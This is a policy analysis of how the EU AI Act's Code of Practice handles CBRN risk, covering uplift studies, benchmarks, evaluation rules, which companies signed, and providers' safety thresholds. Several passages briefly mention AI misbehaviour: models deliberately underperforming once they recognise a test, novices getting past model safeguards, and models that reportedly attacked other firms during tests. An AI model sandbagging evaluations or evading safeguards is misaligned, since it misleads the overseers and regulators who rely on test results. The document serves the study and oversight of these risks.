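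Most studies compare people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet. The participants should be about as skilled as the attackers in the scenario. A study of novices can show whether a model lowers barriers to entry, but a provider that wants to know whether it increases the impact of skilled attackers has to compare experts who have the model with experts who don't.

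The control group's tools determine what a study measures. A comparison with people who have a search engine but no AI shows how much AI helps beyond search, while a comparison with people who have a rival's chatbot shows how much more this particular model helps. A small difference in the second comparison could mean that the new model is weak or that both models are dangerous.

Keeping AI away from a control group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants may use a chatbot at home. They may also share tips with people in the other group. Each of these would make uplift look smaller than it is. Payment can change the result too, because participants with little reason to succeed may give up long before a determined attacker would.

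The Code's criterion is whether a model "significantly" lowers barriers, which differs from statistical significance. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. A very large study could find a statistically significant gain that is too small to matter, and a small study could miss a dangerous one. Researchers have not agreed on how much uplift is too much.

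### What each kind of test can show

Measure 3.2 of the Code lets signatories choose methods that suit the model and the risk, provided that they also do some open-ended testing to look for surprises. Five of its examples are especially relevant to CBRN:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the model has knowledge that an attacker might need | Whether a person would ask the right question and could use the answer |
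| Task-based tests | Whether the model can complete work with several steps, often using software | Obstacles outside the test, such as physical work and getting materials |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists can obtain dangerous help, including kinds nobody had listed | How much a less skilled person would obtain |
| Controlled human studies | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Effects that are small or concern rare successes |
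| Proxies for classified material | Whether the model can solve unclassified problems that resemble secret ones | Whether the resemblance is close enough |

Question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and models do very well on them. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But an expert wrote those questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what has gone wrong and so may never ask about it.

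Task-based tests come closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. One model also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. A robot can do some of the work that would otherwise need trained people, though an attacker would need access to one.

Other tests measure whether a model will help, rather than whether it can. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of refusals. Its results don't establish how capable a model is, because a highly capable model might refuse every request and one that knew very little biology might answer them all badly. A provider also needs capability tests, which show what an attacker could gain if the refusals failed.

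One way to tell is red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an early RAND exercise in which teams planned attacks with or without a language model. The viability of their plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The review also reports that OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant gain from GPT-4 among 100 participants. More recently, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote better plans than people with the internet alone, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). These studies all judged what people wrote, not whether they could carry out an attack.

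Proxies are most useful for nuclear weapons, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret and a company can't lawfully put it in a test. The company can instead use unclassified problems that need similar reasoning. Its staff may be unable to tell how good a substitute these problems are, so it probably needs help from a government body with access to the secret material.

### The standard in Appendix 3

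Appendix 3 of the Code sets out how signatories must carry out model evaluations during a full risk assessment. The lighter tests at trigger points don't have to meet it. Samwald and colleagues require "high scientific and technical rigour", which they divide into three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Evidence for it could include a large enough sample, a check of statistical power, and precautions against training the model on the test questions.
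- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how its test differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

It is hard to achieve all three at once. Anyone with the right access can rerun a question set in an afternoon, but answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. A laboratory trial is more realistic but expensive to repeat.

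The appendix also covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Careless prompting can make a capable model look harmless. Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their scenario and give the model the tools it is likely to have when people use it. Ordinary prompting might be enough for a scenario with a lone beginner, but if the scenario involves a skilled group, testers may have to retrain the model or build software around it, as the group could. Signatories must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming because it has recognised a test.

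Refusals can hide a model's capabilities in the same way, so testers must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must also test the safeguards themselves, and the more its decision to release the model relies on them, the more thorough those tests must be.

The testers need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests qualifications such as a PhD or three years of relevant work. It also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is reasonable for question sets and red-teaming but too short for a substantial laboratory trial. Such a trial can take longer than the time between two model releases, so a provider may have to rely on human studies of older models.

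Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, who can't depend on the provider financially or be under its control. Under one of two exceptions, a provider that has searched early and still can't find anyone qualified may go ahead without outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full process or been on the market before the Code was published, and the provider must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider must not know of any difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk.

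The benchmark condition becomes weak once models score near the maximum. If the reference model scores 98% on a set of biology questions, a much more capable successor might also score 98%. The provider would then need a harder benchmark, and the Code arguably requires one because it requires benchmarks to be state of the art. Without a harder benchmark, whether the stronger model underwent outside evaluation would depend only on the provider's own judgement.

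### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The study's 153 participants worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

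The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other group, of 76, could use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI, so that unfamiliarity with it would not determine the result.

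Participants worked through five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

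Other results tended to favour the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, describes this as a positive trend.

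Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI on the central estimate. The interval runs from 15% to 52%, and the low end would mean AI lowered their success rate.

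The same statistical model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples that chance.

### Why the trial settles so little

The main comparison depends on nine people. If two more members of the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

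When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters also expected far higher rates than the trial found. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds, so a provider can't cite the result as proof that its model is safe.

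A critic also can't cite 1.42 as proof of uplift, because the interval includes 1, which means no effect, and the researchers chose this analysis only after the trial had produced few successes. The interval does suggest that gains of more than 2.6 times on a typical task are unlikely for these novices and these models, but a doubling is still possible and could be serious.

The trial was more careful than most. It had independent checks, and its conclusions stayed the same when the researchers left out the four people in the internet group who admitted to occasional AI use. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on an advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

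Its tasks were also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or avoid the police, but they couldn't ask another person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

The largest gap concerns newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with AI in a project by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Accuracy rose between mid-2025 and 2026, and a 2026 model gave correct recommendations where an earlier one had been wrong.

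Some of the failures in 2025 may therefore have been due to faults that developers have since fixed. Novices with a 2026 model might still fail, because they may be unable to carry out even correct advice. A new trial could test this, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Much larger gains at a computer

Results are very different when the work is entirely digital. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use the internet and several models from 2025, while others had only the internet.

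The study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, so it makes the improvement sound larger than it was. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so the two figures can't be compared directly, but the gain on computer-based tasks is still clearly larger.

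Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. On one set of virology questions, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that the novices were better at virology.

On many of the tests, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. On molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices evidently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. A study of inexperienced users may therefore underestimate what more experienced users could get from the same model, which matters for the Code's rule on elicitation.

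In one test, everyone received the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference. Participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search for the right source, which AI does well. Their explanation is plausible, but the result may also reflect that some models refused to help and that the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

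The study was small for its range of tasks. Ten people without a science background did the written questions, and 47 with technical training did the longer problems, usually one each. Some participants had tested language models before, which few members of the public have done.

The abstract states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information despite the models' safeguards. According to the main text, however, these participants gave "no indication of difficulty" in their written comments, so some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The finding is still a reason to test safeguards with ordinary users as well as professional red-teamers.

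### Is the obstacle knowledge or skill?

The two studies bear on an old argument about what makes biological weapons hard to build. On one view, the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work and watching others. A chatbot can describe a technique, but it can't give someone steady hands or the experience to see that a sample looks wrong. On the other view, the main obstacle is knowing what to do, and AI supplies that knowledge.

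The laboratory trial gives the first view some support. Models that did very well on biology questions made little difference to how many novices finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text only describes. Over the weeks, people who used AI grew less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

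But Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the same trial that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. People had much more trouble assembling DNA, which depended more on choosing the right components, and the models often gave them wrong information for that task.

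In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, attackers' inexperience is a weak defence.

Their experience is relevant, but experts can forget how hard basic skills once were. Specialists overestimated the novices' success in the 2025 trial, which is a reason not to trust such judgements too far. Jia and colleagues could fairly reply that the trial tested a demanding sequence and an attacker would look for an easier one. Settling the point would require testing novices on the easier route, which would be difficult to do safely and even harder to publish.

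Some scientists are unconvinced that chatbots have changed much. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers their net effect on current biological risk relatively limited, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change with models built specifically for biology. Qureshi and colleagues report that other researchers think AI tools are highly likely to significantly help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

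Lack of knowledge was clearly an obstacle in 2025, because wrong advice held people back, and better models reduce that obstacle. Lack of skill was also an obstacle, but how much it mattered varied by task, and nobody has shown that it would stop a patient group with several months and some training. A provider would be unwise to assume either that a high score on a biology test means anyone can carry out an attack, or that the difficulty of laboratory work will stop everyone who tries.

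What researchers record also matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour rather than run formal statistical tests, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description is valuable, as the later work on the transcripts shows. But a signatory to the Code does face a yes-or-no decision about release, and it can't estimate how common success would be from a few well-described cases.

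### Experts and the other three kinds of weapon

Novice studies are a poor guide to skilled attackers, who could gain more from AI than beginners do. Experts can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out good advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has helped trained scientists in other projects but did little for their own participants. Uplift is harder to measure in experts, however, because a virologist may complete a standard task with or without AI. Researchers would have to look for differences in speed, quality or ambition, and they should not ask volunteers to attempt the most ambitious tasks.

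There is even less evidence outside biology. *BioTIER* notes that RAND researchers tested models on chemical as well as biological knowledge and found substantial expertise. But knowledge tests have the limits already described. Both large human studies from 2026 were about biology, and their results can't simply be applied to other kinds of attack with different obstacles.

A provider without good human studies can estimate how much a model would help an attacker by combining knowledge tests, expert judgement and an analysis of which obstacles the model could affect. The estimate may be a wide range, which the safety margin then has to cover.

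### How well do public benchmarks cover CBRN?

Providers often publish scores on well-known benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well six of them cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. The six contain 194,955 questions on subjects from school science to social bias.

The researchers had experts label 597 questions, then compared the labels from three AI models with theirs. The best model agreed well with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used that model to classify all the questions.

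Prandi and colleagues found 17 questions on CBRN capabilities, fewer than one in 10,000 of those they examined. Sixteen came from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Their broader figure of 1.7% for CBRN risk includes another 3,379 questions on related matters such as lawlessness and a tendency to cause harm, so only one in 200 of the questions it covers is about CBRN itself.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. The study counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, but this appears to include nearly 100,000 practice questions distributed for training. Companies don't report scores on those, and leaving them out would roughly halve the study's overall question count. Seventeen questions would still be far too few to assess a risk this complex.

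A more serious limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, but left these out of the six benchmarks in their study. Their figures therefore show that general benchmarks test almost nothing related to CBRN, so providers have good reason not to rely on them. This doesn't mean that companies fail to test for CBRN risks. The researchers acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but object that the public can't use these to hold the companies to account.

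Newer benchmarks such as *ABC-Bench* and *BioTIER* have improved coverage of biology since then, but there is less sign of progress on radiological and nuclear risks. This is partly because publishing dangerous questions could help an attacker. Developers may also accidentally train on questions that are online, which would make the scores meaningless.

Private tests avoid both problems, but then outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Prandi and colleagues suggest that the AI Office issue targeted calls for new evaluation methods. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a separate contract on CBRN risk. If the AI Office had its own tests, it could compare models from different companies on the same terms. It can't easily do that when each provider chooses its own tasks, participants and definition of success.

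## Which providers signed the Code, and why did others decline?

Most leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Neither company named the duty to assess CBRN risk among its objections.

### The list of signatories

On 9 September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page looked like this:

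| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |

All 22 companies have therefore signed the chapter that deals with CBRN, but it applies only to those with a model in the systemic-risk class. The list doesn't show which ones have such a model. The experts who drafted the chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, so on their estimate at least seven of the 22 have no CBRN duties under it. A small company can sign the chapter and have nothing to do until it trains a far more capable model, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much of the risk the Code covers.

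The list of signatories has also changed since 1 August 2025, when it had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By 17 April 2026, the European Commission was listing 28 full signatories plus xAI. Eight small firms, among them Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed by September, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page doesn't include a reason for the departures. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so their absence makes little difference to CBRN risk.

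### xAI signed only the safety chapter

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties for new models began. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, a Reuters report, quotes its statement. xAI said that it "supports AI safety" and that one portion of the Act and the Code promotes it, but that other parts contain requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

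xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, so it promised to take the same steps on CBRN as Google or OpenAI, including setting measurable risk tiers and writing a Model Report. It must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

Although xAI was worried about innovation, it accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties and rejected the lighter ones. xAI says it did so because it supports safety rules. It may also have had commercial reasons, because the safety chapter lets each company set its own limits on acceptable risk, while the copyright chapter affects the data a company can train on.

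### Meta's objections

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he gave three reasons.

Kaplan's first complaint was that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". He has a point, because a signatory makes detailed promises without getting a presumption of conformity, and many of those promises depend on words such as "appropriate" and "significantly". But a company that doesn't sign still faces uncertainty, because Article 55 is much vaguer than the Code and the company has to work out for itself what the article requires.

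He also objected to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", without saying which ones. Some parts of the safety chapter fit that description, since Article 55 doesn't mention a Safety and Security Framework, a Model Report sent to the AI Office by the day of release, or outside evaluators. The drafters could answer that a company can't show it has assessed a risk without writing the assessment down, and that outsiders may catch what its own staff miss. The case for the documents is stronger than the case for outside evaluators, since a company could carry out a competent evaluation on its own. But a voluntary code can go further than the law, and a company that thinks it goes too far can decline to sign, as Meta did.

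Kaplan's third reason was that the Code's over-reach would "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, describes a wider industry argument that companies will have to spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. He expects that some of the most advanced models might reach the EU a few weeks later than other markets. That delay would hurt a European firm whose product depends on the newest model, though the harm would be modest if the extra weeks went into finding a dangerous capability. Much of the delay would come from the Act itself, which Meta can't avoid by refusing the Code.

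In his reported remarks, Kaplan didn't mention weapons or any other particular risk. He also didn't say which measures he disliked, so he may have been objecting to parts of the CBRN process, such as the outside evaluations. But a company can object to the Code's procedure for CBRN risk and still accept that Article 55 requires it to deal with that risk.

Meta was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. On 30 November 2026, the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU release of its AI agent Muse, according to the Cyprus News Agency report *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026). This contact does not show that Meta has moved towards signing or that it has satisfied Article 55.

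### Why the others signed, and with what reservations

Several signatories also had doubts. Google agreed to sign in July 2025 but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The French developer Mistral AI was among the European companies that asked for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral still signed. Its request concerned the timing of the whole law, so we can infer little from it about the company's view of the safety chapter.

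Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Reuters text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region. These are business reasons, and neither company had to agree with every measure to find signing worthwhile.

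OpenAI gave a fuller account on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the company matches its existing practices to the subjects the Code covers:

- For testing, it points to evaluations before release and to the outside specialists in its Red Teaming Network.
- For risk management, it cites its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023 and which it updated in 2025. A newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how its practices align with the Code and other legal requirements.
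- For openness, it publishes system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards, with major releases.
- For outside cooperation, it lists work with the Frontier Model Forum and with American and British government bodies that test AI models.

OpenAI also asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to change with the technology. This reservation is much milder than Meta's, and proportionality is already a principle of the Code.

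The statement never mentions CBRN. Its worked example is cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to its most advanced cyber models and tries to keep attackers from using them. The same approach could suit biology, but the statement doesn't say so. The statement is also OpenAI's description of itself and doesn't go through the Code measure by measure, so a reader can't use it to check whether the company's CBRN tiers or safety margin are adequate. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attempted a more detailed outside comparison of several leading companies' practices with the Code, but used its third draft.

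Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that some people in the EU measured the Code's success by whether large American companies signed it. Each company could therefore threaten not to sign unless the drafters weakened the text. That threat only works if the Commission needs the signature more than the company does. The Commission needed signatures less after 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the Act against companies that had refused to sign.

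### The Chinese developers

No leading Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories in either April or September 2026. The missing companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). The list doesn't show why they hadn't signed by those dates, and Meta's reasons can't be assumed to apply to them.

The Commission nevertheless treats Chinese developers as subject to the Act. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had sent formal questions about safety to roughly ten companies with the most advanced models and questions about copyright to about twenty. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* says she confirmed that Chinese firms were among the recipients, but doesn't name them or say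 which questions they received, so it is unclear whether the Commission has asked any Chinese developer about safety.

### What a provider outside the Code must show

Refusing to sign the Code does not change a provider's duty under the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission said when enforcement began that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including CBRN incidents. It made no exception for companies that had declined to sign.

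Because Meta did not sign the Code, it has to demonstrate compliance by proposing adequate means of its own and persuading the Commission that they work. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. For CBRN, Meta could, for example, describe risk levels differently, but it would still need test results, a reason for finding the remaining risk acceptable and evidence that its safeguards hold up against attack.

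A company that refuses to sign the Code may therefore prepare many of the same documents as a signatory, but it would escape some of the Code's deadlines, which affects what the AI Office learns. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each discover after release that their filters stop far fewer dangerous requests than they had assumed. The signatory has promised to update its Model Report and send it to the AI Office. The non-signatory must still reassess and reduce the risk under Article 55, but unless the failure leads to a serious incident, the AI Office may learn of the failure only if it asks.

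### Is refusing costly or cheap?

The Commission meant to put providers that refused to sign at a disadvantage. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories "streamlined compliance", and ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports that others might face more regulatory scrutiny. Article 101(1) of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine, so signing could reduce a penalty. Signatories also have the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the Code. They can argue there about a disputed measure before anyone enforces it against them.

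There is some evidence that a good relationship with the Commission spares a company formal questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen said in August 2026 that the first requests for safety information had not gone to every provider, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. But she didn't say that these providers had signed the Code, and a company can talk to the Commission without signing it.

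Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from the Commission's questions after an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission sent them requests for information after their models attacked other firms during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked them for more details by late November. Any company would have faced questions after such incidents, so the requests don't prove that refusing to sign has no disadvantages, but they do show that the benefit of signing is limited.

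There is also no public evidence that Meta has faced more scrutiny than the signatories. Euractiv asked the company in August whether the Commission had contacted it and got no immediate reply. The Commission doesn't normally need to announce such contact, so it may have happened. If it hasn't, refusing to sign has had little effect on Meta so far.

The AI Office's limited capacity also reduces the consequences of refusing to sign. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, whereas the experts who drafted the Code had recommended a safety unit of 100. Assessing a company's own method takes longer than checking it against a standard list, so extra scrutiny of non-signatories takes up scarce staff time. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism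 within the EU of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement.

Pressure from Washington could have the same effect. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi the danger was that the US administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. As an American company, Meta might expect its government's support in a dispute, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American too, and they didn't have to give up that support to sign.

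Refusing to sign the Code seems to have few consequences at present, but that could change quickly. A company that has done serious CBRN work can stay outside the Code and submit that work when the AI Office asks, though it would have more to explain and less certainty. A company that has done little would be in a much worse position, because it would have neither a recognised method to point to nor evidence for one of its own. It can avoid the work only until the AI Office asks for it. Much the same is true of a signatory that doesn't keep its promises. In an open letter that Uuk describes in November 2026, several civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

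## How do providers' own CBRN thresholds and safeguards compare with the Code?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all describe dangerous CBRN capabilities in advance and prepare safeguards for them, as the Code requires. Their frameworks fit the Code less well in how they treat nuclear and radiological risks, and in how much weight some of them give to competitors' actions. Most of the thresholds and safeguards predate the Code, so the Code did not cause them.

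### Two kinds of framework

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for regulators. Anthropic's voluntary policy is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and other documents address regulatory requirements that go beyond it. The main such document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before a Californian law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. The framework covers all four CBRN domains and also serves "other regulatory requirements".

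OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. According to OpenAI (2026), the company's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach to severe risks. Google appears to use one document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for both purposes.

A gap in a voluntary policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the Code. For example, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, but its compliance framework covers them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, argues that companies didn't need to separate their voluntary policies from their compliance frameworks. A single document would be easier to check against the Code.

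### Thresholds and attackers

The table shows Anthropic's voluntary policy, because that is where the company sets out its current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 28 May 2026 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Domains | All four by name, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats | Chemical and biological | All four, under shared thresholds |
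| Lower threshold | Tier 2: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Significant help with existing kinds of weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Tracked level: help that creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe" harm |
| Upper threshold | Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the technical work through connected tools | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Critical level: help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
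| Attacker assumed | People with a basic technical background, then experts | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, then a well-funded team | Low- to medium-resourced actors at both levels |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 (Tier 2) | The best AI models of 2023 (upper threshold) | A world without generative AI |
| What follows | No deployment unless safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable | At least the current "ASL-3" protections, extended to more uses at the upper threshold | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at the critical level |

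ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of filters, access controls and security measures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI and Anthropic have separate thresholds for unskilled and skilled attackers, which matches the Code's distinction between lowering barriers and increasing impact. Google's two levels differ only in how much harm would follow. A model that gave beginners little help but was very useful to a well-funded group might not reach either of Google's levels. In March 2025, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but its 2026 policy has no such category.

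The comparisons with 2021, 2023 or a world without generative AI are sensible because a fixed baseline counts the whole increase, including what builds up from one model to the next. If five successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 10% over the model before, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the chance by 61%.

The companies also differ widely on how much harm counts as serious. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Google sets no figure, and the GovAI post criticises it for not explaining where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins. The Code sets no figure either, so a signatory can take any of these approaches if it can justify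 the choice.

It is harder to tell whether the thresholds are *measurable*, as Measure 4.1 requires, because "meaningful" assistance and "severe scale" do not specify a measurement. OpenAI supplements these terms with tests whose scores it has linked in advance to each tier, and Google with "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Neither framework includes the scores. Publishing them could help a company's rivals train models for the test, but withholding them means that only the AI Office can check whether the thresholds are strict.

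Anthropic has moved further from fixed measures. It now thinks it can't specify in detail which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold, and prefers to ask for a strong argument that the model is safe. This approach is reasonable given how quickly tests go out of date, but it suits the Code less well because a company can adjust an argument more easily than a numerical threshold after seeing the results.

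### Meta, xAI, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall grades partly depend on whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so its separate grades for safety frameworks are more useful here. Seven reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google's a C, Meta's a C-, xAI's a D and Mistral's an F.

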